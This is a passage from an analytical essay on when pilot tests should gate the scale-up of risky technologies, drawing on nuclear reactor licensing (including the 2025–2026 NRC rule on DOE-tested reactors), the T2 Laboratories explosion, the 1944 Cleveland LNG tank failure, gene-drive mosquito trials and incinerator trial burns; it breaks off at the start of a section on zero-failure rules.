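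Some start-up tests are slow or hard on the equipment, and their results depend more on the design than on the individual plant. Westinghouse therefore assigned certain AP1000 tests to the first plant only. These include measuring how well the core cools by natural circulation with the pumps off, and how the water tank inside the containment building heats up as it absorbs heat from the reactor. Each of the first three plants has to test the tanks that feed cold water into the reactor in an emergency, and the valves that lower the reactor's pressure so that more water can flow in. Three sets of results give some idea of how much plants built to the same design differ.

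These tests reduce the work required for later plants, but construction of those plants does not have to wait for the results. When the first AP1000 started up at Sanmen in China in 2018, five others were already under construction in China and the US state of Georgia. If Sanmen had revealed a serious design flaw, all six plants would have needed correcting. The AP1000 programme had a pilot, tests and criteria for judging them, but no ban on building more plants until the pilot passed.

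### The fast route of 2025

In May 2025 President Trump gave developers an incentive to test reactors outside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) system. The NRC licenses commercial reactors, while the Department of Energy and the Department of Defense can authorize non-commercial ones, including demonstrations, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD* (2026). Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the NRC to set up an expedited path for designs that either department has tested and that have "demonstrated the ability to function safely". The NRC's review must "focus solely" on risks from the new commercial use and not revisit risks the department has already addressed.

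The President complained that the NRC had given up too much to prevent remote accidents. Only two of the reactors it had authorized since 1978 had entered commercial operation. He also gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide each application to build and run a new reactor. But the order doesn't define what counts as functioning safely, set a minimum power or length of operation for the test, or list the test conditions.

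A companion order, 14301, put advanced test reactors under the Department of Energy on the ground that they were for research, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The order also set a goal of bringing three advanced reactors to criticality by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th anniversary. The department launched its Reactor Pilot Program to meet that goal.

Four reactors reached criticality by the deadline, all within a month, according to POWER's *Aalo Atomics' Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026). Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 was the first, at Idaho National Laboratory on 4 June. Valar Atomics' Ward 250 followed in Utah on 18 June, then Deployable Energy's Unity on 30 June and Aalo Atomics' test reactor at 12:20 a.m. on 4 July, both in Idaho. Three of the four came from the pilot programme, and Unity came from a separate initiative. The Department of Energy (2026)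 declared the President's goal met when Unity started.

By then the four had made modest progress. Each had completed a zero-power test, in which a chain reaction sustains itself while producing almost no heat. New Atlas' *Modular next-gen US nuclear reactor goes critical* (2026) says the test at Mark-0 was meant to check the computer models of the core, its geometry and its control rods, without significant heat or any need for active coolant flow. In a statement carried by POWER's *Valar Atomic's Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026), Valar distinguished reaching criticality from running at power: "Criticality proves the physics; power operations prove the engineering." The company added that Ward 250 already had its cooling and control systems in place and had begun to raise power, initially towards 100 kilowatts of heat.

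Aalo has much left to do after its July reactor, which was a full-scale core built to run at near-zero power. A separate rig without nuclear fuel, due to start in autumn 2026, will circulate 60,000 pounds of hot liquid sodium, the coolant. The company intends to combine fuel and sodium only after that, in a plant producing 30 megawatts of heat and 10 of electricity. It wants to use that plant to test pump failures, rapid changes in load and refuelling, and to run it for 100 hours at full power. The product it hopes to sell would connect five such reactors to one turbine.

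The Department of Energy (2026) announced that "Aalo-X" had completed a zero-power demonstration, but Aalo calls the reactor tested in July its Critical Test Reactor and uses "Aalo-X" for the later 30-megawatt plant. An official who read only the announcement could believe that the department had tested the power plant. Aalo had finished excavating for its second full-scale reactor before the July test, and was preparing to pour concrete before the sodium rig had run.

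### What the NRC accepts from those tests

Under section 50.43(e), a zero-power run falls far short of prototype testing. It produces no data at working temperatures, during a loss of coolant, or from a core containing used fuel. It does produce good data for checking the computer codes that predict the chain reaction, so it can support one part of a case that otherwise rests on analysis and other tests.

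The NRC's first draft of the new rule, proposed in April 2026, was looser. It added a third option to analysis and prototype testing (NRC, 2026). An application could qualify if it included "consideration of relevant information" from a design that one of the departments had authorized and tested and that had shown it could function safely. The applicant would also have to identify how the earlier authorization satisfied NRC regulations and address any changes in design, hazards, site or safety assumptions.

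In May, thirteen groups critical of nuclear power told the agency to withdraw the draft (Beyond Nuclear and NIRS, *Comments by Beyond Nuclear, Inc., Nuclear Information and Resource Service*, 2026). They argued that it changed the safety standard, broke several statutes and gave part of the NRC's duty to a department that promotes the technology. One of the groups, PeaceWorks Kansas City, objected to the pace of a project to run a reactor at the bottom of a mile-deep borehole in Kansas. The project became public only in December 2025, with criticality planned for July. The reactor was not among the four that met that date.

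The groups had a good argument about the wording, although some of them oppose nuclear power altogether and would probably oppose any faster route to it. The existing options required a developer to demonstrate each safety feature or test a whole prototype. Under the draft, an applicant could have claimed that "consideration" of a department's test was an alternative to both.

The NRC changed the text before finalizing the rule in autumn 2026. It put the new provision in a separate paragraph, 50.43(f), under which an earlier authorization is a way to show that a design satisfies 50.43(e) and no longer an alternative to it. The NRC also softened its description of the order, writing in April that it "requires" an expedited pathway and in the final rule that it "contemplates" one. Applicants still have to address every relevant difference between the demonstration and the commercial plant.

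ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports 136 separate comments on the proposal. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* lists Valar, the borehole company Deep Fission and the Heritage Foundation among the supporters, who called the ordinary route slow and expensive. The sceptics included the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department. Opponents feared that classified test data would escape civilian scrutiny, and that the DOE and DOD accept different levels of risk and different containment. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently and that the safety requirements had not changed.

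On paper, a short test cannot replace the NRC's review. Whether it does in practice will depend on how hard reviewers press applicants about what the test left out, and the agency has been losing the people best able to do that. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the departing staff were "the very senior, most experienced folks". The President's instruction not to revisit risks also stands, so a reviewer who wants to reopen a question about cooling at full power will have to argue that the department never addressed it. That should be easy after a zero-power test but harder after a few weeks at partial power.

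The NRC could not quantify the savings, which depend on how many applicants use the route and how closely their plants match the demonstrations. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that the agency issued voluntary guidance for these applicants on 23 November 2026, after receiving 56 comments on a draft. More demonstrations are coming. In August the Army awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies for small reactors at military bases. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* also proposes a much wider revision of the agency's licensing rules.

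The new route lets developers seek a commercial licence without a pilot but rewards those that run one, so it is not a scale-up gate. It may well produce more pilots than a ban would, but it also gives developers a reason to choose the quickest test that qualifies.

### When a gate pays

A simple calculation can show whether a wait is worth its price. Let *q* be the chance that the design has a serious flaw, *r* the chance that the pilot reveals it if it exists, *N* the number of copies, and *H* the loss at each copy if the flaw stays hidden until the copies are running. On average the gate saves the product of the four. Its cost is *m*, the number of months by which it delays the copies, times *d*, the cost of each month. The gate pays if

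*q* × *r* × *N* × *H* > *m* × *d*

Suppose a hypothetical design has a 30 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and a pilot has a 70 per cent chance of revealing that flaw if it exists. If the flaw went undetected, eight copies would be built and each would lose $200 million. The pilot's expected saving is therefore 0.3 × 0.7 × 8 × $200 million, or $336 million. If requiring the pilot delays the copies by 18 months at $10 million a month, the delay costs $180 million, leaving an expected net saving of $156 million.

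Now suppose the pilot has only a 30 per cent chance of exposing the flaw. The expected saving drops to $144 million, which is less than the cost of the delay. The two are equal when the chance is 37.5 per cent. At the original 70 per cent, each copy adds $42 million to the expected saving, so the saving exceeds the cost of the delay with five or more copies but not with four.

The value of *r* also depends on the kind of flaw. A zero-power test might reveal nine out of ten mistakes in predicting the chain reaction but no flaws in the pumps. A sponsor can hide this difference by quoting a single figure for how good the test is. A law that names only a milestone, such as criticality, encourages the developer to pick a pilot with a low *r*.

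The formula assumes that all the copies share the flaw, since a pilot reveals little about bad workmanship elsewhere, and that the owner can fix it cheaply once the pilot has exposed it. It leaves out false alarms, in which a sound design fails its test and the copies are delayed unnecessarily. It also counts only the delay that the gate adds. If permits would have delayed the copies for those 18 months anyway, *m* is zero and the gate costs almost nothing. Most of the Army's mainland incinerators were in roughly that position.

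It can also compare positions for the gate. Suppose that $80 million of the $200 million loss is the cost of rebuilding a finished copy, and the other $120 million comes from accidents and lost output once it is running. A gate on construction prevents both losses but causes an 18-month delay. If the gate is on first operation instead, it prevents only the $120 million loss. The copies can be built during the tests, though, so assume the delay is six months.

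| Gate position | Chance the pilot reveals the flaw | Expected saving | Cost of delay | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 70% | $336m | $180m | +$156m |
| First operation | 70% | $202m | $60m | +$142m |
| Construction | 30% | $144m | $180m | −$36m |
| First operation | 30% | $86m | $60m | +$26m |

On these figures, it is slightly better to delay construction until the pilot passes, provided the pilot can reveal a lot. A weak pilot is too unreliable to justify stopping all the building work, so only the later gate is worth having. Different figures would change how revealing a pilot must be to justify delaying construction, but in general a pilot that can reveal less justifies a shorter delay.

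### When waiting is itself dangerous

A month of delay can mean continued danger as well as wage costs and lost income. The Army's ageing rockets might have leaked or caught fire while the incinerators were delayed. Trump made a similar argument about reactors in Executive Order 14300, noting that other energy sources also carry risks, such as pollution.

In the model, such harm belongs in *d*. If each month of delay brings a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 billion accident, that adds $10 million a month, and *d* doubles to $20 million. The 18-month wait then costs $360 million, and the gate on construction loses money even with the more revealing pilot. The gate on first operation costs $120 million and still comes out about $82 million ahead.

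Money and lives do not always convert so neatly, and often nobody knows the monthly chance of an accident, as with the Army's rockets. A regulator in that position should use the pilot period to measure the danger of waiting, so that it can shorten the wait if the danger is greater than it thought.

Waiting can be worthwhile when a choice cannot be undone and better information is on the way. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that comparing average gains with average losses in such cases makes people commit too soon, because the comparison leaves out the value of still being able to change one's mind. Economists call this option value. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business decisions and argued that a firm should often delay a project even when its expected return is positive.

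Suppose each of the eight invented plants would earn $100 million if the design is sound and $200 million less if it is flawed. Building all eight at once has an expected value of 8 × ($100 million − 0.3 × $200 million), or $320 million, so a manager who asks only whether the project is worth doing would go ahead. With the 70 per cent pilot, the chance of an undetected flaw falls from 30 to 9 per cent, and the expected value rises to $656 million, or $476 million after subtracting the cost of the delay. That is $156 million more than building all eight at once, the same gain as in the first calculation.

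Waiting has no option value if no result would change what the owner does next. If the eight plants will go ahead whatever the pilot shows, the pilot may be useful to engineers, but the owner gains nothing by waiting. The option value is also small if the owner can cheaply reverse the expansion. Shutting and repairing a reactor is expensive but possible, while it may be impossible to recover a modified organism that has spread. The same chance of a flaw therefore justifies a longer wait before releasing the organism.

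Waiting is also worthwhile only if it brings information. In the simplest models, information arrives by itself as time passes. But most information about a new technology comes from operating it, so a ban with no pilot can last for years without teaching anyone anything. The 1970s limit on reactor size partly avoided this problem because large plants already under construction later provided operating experience.

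Irreversible harm can also be a reason to go ahead. If a rocket ignites in storage, an incinerator built later cannot undo the damage, and a supplier that closes during a long wait may never reopen. Where both building and waiting can do permanent harm, a legislature can let construction continue but forbid operation until the pilot passes. The owner then risks some money on plants that may need rebuilding, but they can start soon after the pilot succeeds.

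## Whether the pilot's results carry over to the copies

A successful pilot is good evidence about its copies only if the copies resemble it. Engineers call this resemblance representativeness, and the calculation of when a gate is worthwhile assumed it. In practice, the copies may be larger than the pilot or follow drawings changed after the test. Owners may also order them before the pilot has run for long, or put them in surroundings where the technology behaves differently.

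### Why a larger vessel runs hotter

Many chemical reactions give off heat, which has to escape through the walls of the vessel. If an engineer enlarges a vessel of length *L* without changing its shape, the heat produced grows with the volume of the mixture, in proportion to *L*³, but the wall area that removes it grows only in proportion to *L*². Cooling per unit of volume therefore falls as 1/*L*.

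A cubic vessel with sides of 10 centimetres holds one litre and has 0.06 square metres of wall. One with sides ten times as long holds 1,000 litres but has only 100 times the wall, 6 square metres. Suppose the mixture gives off 20 watts per litre, and each square metre of wall removes 200 watts for every degree Celsius by which the mixture is hotter than the coolant. In the small vessel, the mixture gives off 20 watts and settles about 1.7 degrees above the coolant. In the large one it gives off 20,000 watts, so it would have to be about 17 degrees above the coolant to lose heat as fast as it produces it.

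But the temperature would not settle there. As a rule of thumb, a reaction runs twice as fast for every 10 degrees of warming, so 15 extra degrees would nearly triple the rate at which it produces heat. On these figures, the walls of the large vessel never remove heat as fast as the reaction produces it. The mixture keeps getting hotter and the reaction keeps speeding up until the ingredients run out or the vessel bursts. Chemists call this a runaway reaction, and a test in the one-litre vessel would not have revealed the danger.

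T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, made a much bigger jump in scale. Its owners, a chemist and a chemical engineer, had never worked with reactive chemical processes before they set out to make the petrol additive MCMT. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), the chemist ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor in 2000 and 2001. The reactor sometimes needed heating but never cooling. T2 then bought a second-hand reactor that held 2,450 gallons, or about 9,300 litres. If the two vessels had the same shape, the larger one would be 21 times as long and have one twenty-first of the cooling surface per litre.

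The first full-scale batch, in January 2004, overheated in the first of three steps, and T2 added cooling to that step. The reaction in the fifth batch ran out of control, and the tenth batch got hotter than expected. T2 changed the recipe each time, so it could not isolate the cause. After the eleventh batch, the engineer told investors that the plant had started up successfully. In July 2005, at batch 42, the company made its batches a third larger, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no record that anyone had analysed how this would affect cooling or pressure relief.

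On 19 December 2007, during batch 175, the operator reported a cooling problem at 1:23 p.m. Ten minutes later the reactor burst and its contents exploded with the force of 1,400 pounds of TNT. Four people died, including the engineer, and 32 were injured, most of them at neighbouring businesses.

The Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, had a laboratory test T2's recipe in sealed cells. The intended reaction, between sodium and one of the other ingredients, began at about 350°F. Above 390°F the sodium also reacted with the solvent, and this second reaction raised the temperature by 2,340°F a minute and burst the cells. T2's chemist had never let his glass reactor go above 380°F.

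T2 had completed 133 of the larger batches before the explosion, so size alone did not destroy the plant. The Board concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause. The cooling system had no backup, so one stuck valve or blocked pipe could disable it. The safety disk meant to vent excess pressure was set to burst at 400 pounds per square inch, which was too late to help once the second reaction had begun. A disk set to burst at 75 pounds would probably have prevented the disaster. But scaling up had made cooling indispensable, and the 110 test batches had not prepared the owners for a cooling failure.

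A small test can be representative. A chemist can insulate a small sample so that it keeps its heat, as the middle of a large vessel does, and then let the temperature rise past the intended range. T2 would have learned more about the hazard from a few such tests than from another hundred batches in the glass reactor. One of its design consultants had recommended a formal hazard study during the scale-up, which would probably have led to this kind of testing, but the Board found no evidence that T2 did the study.

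### Cleveland's fourth tank

After a cold January in 1940 left the eastern United States short of gas, the East Ohio Gas Company looked for a way to store more of it in Cleveland. Extending a pipeline would have cost $2.5 million. A plant that liquefied gas at −260°F and vaporised it when customers needed it would cost $750,000, according to *Early LNG Experience in the US*, Lemoff's 2010 presentation for the National Fire Protection Association. Before construction, Time's *Utilities Liquid Gas* reported that the plant would bring "the fire hazard to zero".

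There was a pilot. Hope Gas, a West Virginia utility, built a small liquefaction plant at Cornwell in 1940. East Ohio started building in September of that year, so the pilot could have run for eight months at most. The Cleveland plant opened in early 1941 with three spherical tanks, and these worked. The company then added a fourth tank, in 1942 according to the Encyclopedia of Cleveland History's *East Ohio Gas Co. Explosion and Fire* and in 1943 according to Lemoff, who gives these details:

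| | Tanks 1 to 3 | Tank 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Spheres, 57 feet across | Cylinder with curved ends, 70 feet across and 42 feet high |
| Capacity, as gas | 50 million cubic feet each | 100 million cubic feet |
| Inner shell | Low-carbon steel with 3.5% nickel | The same steel |
| Insulation | 3 feet of cork | 3 feet of rock wool |
| Support for the inner tank | Solid cork | 30 wooden posts |

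The designers changed the shape for safety, and cost was not a factor. They feared that a very large sphere would flex too much as it filled and emptied. But neither the West Virginia pilot nor the three spheres had tested the new shape or its wooden supports.

When crews first cooled tank 4, a plate in the bottom cracked. They replaced the damaged section and added extra thermometers and perforated copper tubing to spread the incoming liquid more evenly. The second cooling went well, and the tank entered service. The first cooling was in effect a pilot in which the new design failed, but the company treated the crack as a defect in one plate.

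At 2:40 p.m. on 20 October 1944, tank 4 broke open and released 1.1 million gallons of liquefied gas. The builders had meant the low concrete dams around the tanks only for minor leaks. The liquid ran down 62nd Street and into the sewers, where it turned to vapour and exploded. Twenty minutes later one of the spheres collapsed in the fire. Blanchard's compilation *1944 — Oct 20, LNG tank explosion and fire, East Ohio Gas Co* documents the county coroner's count of 128 deaths and later accounts that range up to 136. The fire also destroyed 79 homes.

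Elliott, Seibel and colleagues (1946) wrote the official account for the US Bureau of Mines, *Report on investigation of fire at liquefaction, storage, and regasification plant*. Summaries of the report differ on the cause. According to an industry history that Blanchard quotes, the Bureau found that cold had made the inner shell brittle. The history also attributes the choice of metal to wartime shortages of stainless steel. According to Lemoff's summary, the Bureau could not establish a definitive cause but named three contributing factors: the wooden support, a steel prone to brittle failure, and a flaw in the tank or its welds.

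Lemoff's account of the steel is more convincing, because the company had used the same alloy in the spheres before the United States entered the war. The designers of tank 4 knew that the metal was so brittle at the temperature of liquefied gas that "a sledge might be driven through it". They went ahead because the spheres had not failed. A 1940 trade article had listed the alloy among suitable metals based on impact tests at −50°F, 210 degrees warmer than the liquid it had to contain.

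The design change therefore explains only part of the disaster, and nobody can say how large a part. The wooden posts were new to tank 4, but all four tanks were made of the same brittle steel, and any of them could have had a bad weld. The spheres had run for more than three and a half years without failing, and two of them survived the fire, which suggests that something particular to tank 4 contributed to the failure. But the spheres' record gave no assurance that a tank with a different shape, twice the volume and different supports would be safe.

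American companies lost interest in liquefied gas for more than a decade. When the industry revived, it tested tank designs more deliberately. In 1961 a French consortium converted an old cargo ship, the *Beauvais*, to carry three experimental tanks, two of which used steel with 9 per cent nickel. Both performed satisfactorily, according to *Nine Percent Nickel*, a publication of the Nickel Institute, which is a trade body that promotes nickel. In 1967 the first American fire standard for liquefied gas plants required tanks to be made of 9 per cent nickel steel, aluminium or concrete, and to be surrounded by dikes.

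### Reactors ordered ahead of experience

A pilot also loses value if owners order much larger successors before it produces results. Dresden 1, which opened near Chicago in 1960, generated about 200 megawatts of electricity. In 1963 a New Jersey utility ordered Oyster Creek, at more than 500 megawatts, and it started commercial operation in December 1969. The Tennessee Valley Authority had ordered Browns Ferry three years before that, with units of more than 1,000 megawatts each. The first unit entered service in 1974, when utilities were already planning plants of 1,300 megawatts.

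Utilities wanted big reactors because a plant's output grows faster than the steel and concrete needed to build it. Big vessels are hard to cool for much the same geometric reason. A common rule of thumb is that equipment cost is proportional to capacity raised to the power of 0.6, so doubling capacity raises the cost by only 52 per cent and cuts the cost per megawatt by about a quarter.

But size also made accidents harder to contain. For a short time after a reactor shuts down, its fuel still gives off 6 or 7 per cent of the heat it produced at full power. That is about 45 megawatts at Dresden 1, and about 250 in a reactor producing 3,800 megawatts of heat, the limit the Atomic Energy Commission later set. In the mid-1960s the Commission's advisers recognised that a melting core of the larger size might break through the containment building. Safety then depended on emergency pumps delivering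 water before the core could melt.

Nobody had tested this kind of emergency cooling system on a large reactor. In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho tested one on a tiny electrically heated model, and most of the emergency water never reached the simulated core. Reactor manufacturers replied that the model was too small to represent a real plant. That was a fair objection, but it applied equally to small tests with reassuring results. The Commission tightened its rules on emergency cooling in 1971 and again in 1973. The first test of this kind with a nuclear core, also in Idaho, was in December 1978 and went better than the computer codes had predicted. By then about seventy commercial reactors were running in the United States.

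The Atomic Energy Commission announced its cap on reactor size in March 1973. It wanted to let experience accumulate and to reduce its staff's workload, because each increase in size had brought design changes that reviewers had to check, and the number of applications was rising fast. The cap was 3,800 megawatts of heat. A plant turns roughly a third of its heat into electricity, so this allowed almost 1,300 megawatts of electricity, close to the largest designs on offer. Utilities could still order plants nearly a fifth bigger than the 1,100-megawatt ones that were just starting up. But they soon stopped wanting such plants, and they later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, so the cap had little effect.

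Building many reactors before gaining experience with their design led to expensive corrections. In 1975, while testing a newer type of containment, General Electric found that steam rushing into the cooling pool after a pipe break would strain the structure in ways the designers of its older Mark I containment had not allowed for. Utilities had already built or were building more than twenty reactors with the Mark I, including those at Browns Ferry, and they spent years reinforcing the containments.

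Charles Komanoff, in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), calculated that the real cost per kilowatt of new American reactors rose by 142 per cent between the end of 1971 and the end of 1978, against 68 per cent for coal plants. Robin Cantor and James Hewlett, in *The Economics of Nuclear Power* (1988), found that larger reactors would have been cheaper per kilowatt if they had taken no longer to build, but that they did take longer, which cancelled the saving.

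The effect of plant size is hard to separate from the effects of other changes at the time. In July 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that the Commission had to revise how it considered environmental effects other than radiation. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3* treats the ruling, which was unrelated to plant size, as a cause of delay. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), attributed more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising labour. They also found that later plants of a given design tended to cost more than the first.

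So a strict gate on reactor size would not have prevented most of the cost increase. It could have reduced the number of plants that needed the same correction, as with the Mark I containments, but only if the pilot had included a realistic test of a pipe break, because several years of ordinary operation would not have revealed the problem.

### A different place, and a pilot that spreads

Even an exact copy can behave differently somewhere else. Maize has almost no wild relatives in Europe but grows beside them in Mexico, so a German field trial in which modified maize never crossed with a wild plant would not show how likely crossing is in Mexico. The European Union's directive on modified organisms requires developers to enlarge releases step by step. It also addresses differences between sites by requiring an application for marketing to consider the diversity of the places where people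 will use the organism.

The World Health Organization applies similar reasoning to mosquitoes modified to fight malaria or dengue. Its *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) sets out four phases:

1. Researchers study the mosquitoes in laboratories and indoor cages.
2. They run small field trials under confinement, either physical, as in a large outdoor cage, or ecological, as on an island.
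3. They release mosquitoes openly in stages, increasing the size and duration and adding sites with different conditions.
4. Once a programme is in regular use, health authorities monitor its safety and effectiveness.

Researchers can go back a phase if something goes wrong, provided the modified mosquitoes die out when releases stop. With a gene drive, researchers can't assume this. An animal normally passes a given gene copy to half its offspring, but a gene drive copies itself from one chromosome to the matching one, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. It can therefore spread through a population even if it harms the animals that carry it.

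Let *p* be the drive's share of all copies of the gene in a population, and *c* the probability that the drive copies itself in a parent that inherited it from one side only. If mosquitoes mate at random and the drive does not affect survival, its share in the next generation is

*p* + *c* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

An ordinary inserted gene has a *c* of zero, so its share stays the same. With a *c* of 0.95, a drive that starts at one copy in a thousand reaches 3 per cent after five generations, 54 per cent after ten and 94 per cent after twelve. Mosquitoes can produce a generation a month in good conditions, so a small release could spread across a region within about a year. Real drives would spread more slowly, because some reduce fertility, wild populations are patchy and resistance can evolve.

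There is therefore no contained way to pilot this kind of self-spreading gene drive in the field. A cage contains the mosquitoes but is a poor substitute for the field. Hammond, Pollegioni and colleagues, in *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages* (2021), wiped out caged populations within a year, but the cages had no predators or seasons and much less genetic variety than the wild. An open release would test the drive under wild conditions, but without containment. Even a remote village may not be isolated. Huestis, Dao and colleagues, in *Windborne long-distance migration of malaria mosquitoes in the Sahel* (2019), caught malaria mosquitoes in nets hung from balloons as high as 290 metres above Mali and estimated that the wind could carry them hundreds of kilometres.

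An island far from shore is a better compromise, though ships also carry mosquitoes. Another is to test a drive that geneticists have split into parts so that it fades after some generations. Such a trial could show how the drive behaves in wild mosquitoes, but not how far the permanent version would travel. James, Collins and colleagues, in *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes* (2018), recommended planning even the first small release on the assumption that the gene might persist and spread. That moves the real decision to before the field pilot, when the evidence comes only from cages, models and simpler strains. (Publishing an AI model's weights is irreversible in a similar way.)

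Target Malaria, a research consortium that hopes eventually to use gene drives in Africa, began with strains that had no gene drive. In July 2019 its partners in Burkina Faso released about 6,400 modified sterile male mosquitoes in the village of Bana. Sterile males leave no descendants, so the pilot was very safe but could not show how a gene spreads. It did give reason for caution about laboratory results, because Yao and colleagues reported in *Mark-release-recapture experiment in Burkina Faso* (2022) that the modified males survived less well and travelled less far than unmodified males released with them.

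The next strain was fertile and produced mostly male offspring. It also had no gene drive, so its modification would have gradually disappeared. The team released these mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan on 11 August 2025, with approval from the national regulators. A week later the authorities sealed the insectaries. On 22 August the government, a military regime since 2022, ended all of Target Malaria's work in the country and ordered its samples destroyed. The consortium said it had complied with national law throughout. Local campaigners had opposed the project for years, and the government did not cite a failed test in its announcement.

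The programme thus ended for political reasons after passing the regulators' checks. The government could still stop it because the released strain would die out. If the release had been a working gene drive, the same order eleven days later might have come too late. Neighbouring countries have reason to want a say before such a trial, since their own mosquitoes would become part of it.

### Keeping the copies close to the pilot

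The most direct remedy is to freeze the design. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Programmatic Information for the Licensing of Standardized Nuclear Power Plants* (1974) explained how the agency's staff would handle two options, a standard design and a set of duplicate plants. With duplicate plants, reviewers could examine one set of drawings for several plants. A group of utilities took this approach in the 1970s but finished only two of the plants, Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas.

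Freezing a design makes the pilot's results more relevant, but it also preserves any flaw the pilot missed and blocks improvements. The Army would have gained little from the Johnston Atoll tests if it had been unable to change the design at Tooele. Most regulators therefore allow changes but require somebody to review each one. The federal process safety rules for American chemical plants include a procedure for managing changes. Those rules did not cover T2 because its mixture did not meet the official definition of a flammable liquid and none of its ingredients was on the list of regulated toxic chemicals. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had found in 2002 that more than half of 167 serious accidents with reactive chemicals involved substances outside the main federal safety rules.

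Change review depends heavily on who decides that a change is minor. An American reactor owner can alter a plant without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission first unless the change meets certain criteria, such as raising the chance of an accident more than minimally or creating a new kind of accident. The owner makes that judgement, and inspectors may check it later. Southern California Edison used this procedure when it replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant. It treated the new generators largely as like-for-like replacements, although they had more tubes than the originals and a different arrangement of supports. In January 2012 a tube in one reactor began to leak after less than a year of operation, and inspectors found that tubes had been vibrating against each other. Edison closed the plant permanently in 2013.

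An automatic rule would be harder to evade than one that relies on the owner's judgement. For example, any change to the shape, material or supports of a pressure vessel could count as a new design until a test shows otherwise. Cleveland's fourth tank would have counted as a new design on two of those three grounds. Such a rule would also catch many harmless changes, and it would give owners a reason to keep an inferior part rather than repeat a test.

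Regulators can also limit the size of each step. T2 could have run reactors of 10, 100 and 1,000 litres before going from one litre to 9,300. Each tenfold increase in volume cuts the cooling surface per litre by a factor of only 2.2, and the owners would probably have learned that the reaction needed cooling while the reactor was still too small for a runaway to do much damage. Such steps add time and expense. They work best where behaviour changes smoothly with size, which is also a condition for predicting large AI training runs from small ones. A hazard that appears only past a threshold, like T2's second reaction at 390°F, can go unnoticed through many small steps unless somebody deliberately tests beyond normal conditions.

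The last remedy is to repeat, at each new site, the parts of the test that depend on local conditions or workmanship. A long record elsewhere can't replace this, as an oil tank investigated by the National Bureau of Standards shows. The tank had reportedly served near Cleveland for over 40 years before Ashland Oil took it apart in 1986 and rebuilt it at Floreffe, near Pittsburgh. It entered service there in August 1987. In January 1988, when Ashland first filled it close to the top at the new site, it split open, and the diesel contaminated the drinking water of towns along the Monongahela and Ohio rivers. Ashland had not first tested the rebuilt tank by filling it to the top with water. Water is denser than diesel, so that test would have loaded the steel more heavily, and a failure would have spilled only water.

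## How much evidence is enough

Even if a pilot matches its copies exactly, its owner has to decide how long to run it. Some hazards are present in every hour of operation, so a test of a few days can measure them. Others are accidents that happen once in many years, so a dangerous plant can easily complete a long test without one.

### What a trial burn can measure

Most American hazardous waste incinerators have had to go through a test called a trial burn, under rules that date from the Environmental Protection Agency's *Incinerator Standards for Owners and Operators of Hazardous Waste Management Facilities* (1981). The test measures destruction and removal efficiency, the share of a chemical in the waste that the plant destroys or captures before the exhaust leaves the stack. If *W*in is the mass of the chemical fed in per hour and *W*out is the mass that escapes, the efficiency is

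(*W*in − *W*out) / *W*in × 100%

Section 264.343 of the federal regulations, which FindLaw reproduces, requires an incinerator to destroy or remove 99.99 per cent of each chemical named in its permit. An incinerator that takes in 100 kilograms of a named chemical an hour may therefore release at most 10 grams of it an hour. For a few wastes associated with dioxins, the requirement is 99.9999 per cent, which lowers that limit to a tenth of a gram. The regulator names chemicals that are abundant in the waste or hard to burn, reasoning that a furnace that destroys those will also destroy the easier ones.

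A new incinerator needs some adjustment before anyone can test it fairly. The rules allow it to burn hazardous waste for at most 720 hours (30 days of continuous running) before the trial burn, and only under conditions likely to meet the standard. The Ohio Administrative Code sets the same limit. A related rule for boilers and industrial furnaces, in the eCFR, lets the regulator extend the period once, by up to 720 hours, if the owner shows good cause.

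Operators usually run the trial burn under the worst conditions they expect to need. They feed in waste at the highest rate, hold the furnace at the lowest temperature, and keep the gas moving fast so that the chemicals have little time to burn. If the incinerator meets the standard under these conditions, it should also meet it under milder ones. According to FindLaw's text of the next section, the permit then turns the conditions that the burn showed to be sufficient into operating limits. This discourages easy tests, because an operator that chooses one is more likely to pass but must then run the plant within tighter limits for years.

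After the trial burn, inspectors can enforce the standard by checking temperatures and feed rates. Keeping to the permit's limits counts as meeting the standard, though the regulator can change or revoke the permit if evidence shows the limits are too loose.

A short test is enough because a furnace destroys so many molecules every hour that the share that escapes hardly varies by chance. The larger uncertainties come from the instruments and the choice of test conditions. If a laboratory cannot detect less than a gram an hour, for example, the operator has to feed in at least 10 kilograms an hour to demonstrate 99.99 per cent destruction, and at least a tonne an hour to demonstrate 99.9999 per cent.

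The measure also ignores any new toxic compounds that form in the furnace, because it counts only the original chemical. Since it is a percentage, it allows an incinerator with ten times the feed to release ten times as much of that chemical. Like the hourly destruction goals that the Johnston Atoll plant missed, it describes normal operation and gives no estimate of how often the plant will have a serious accident.

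### The zero-failure rule

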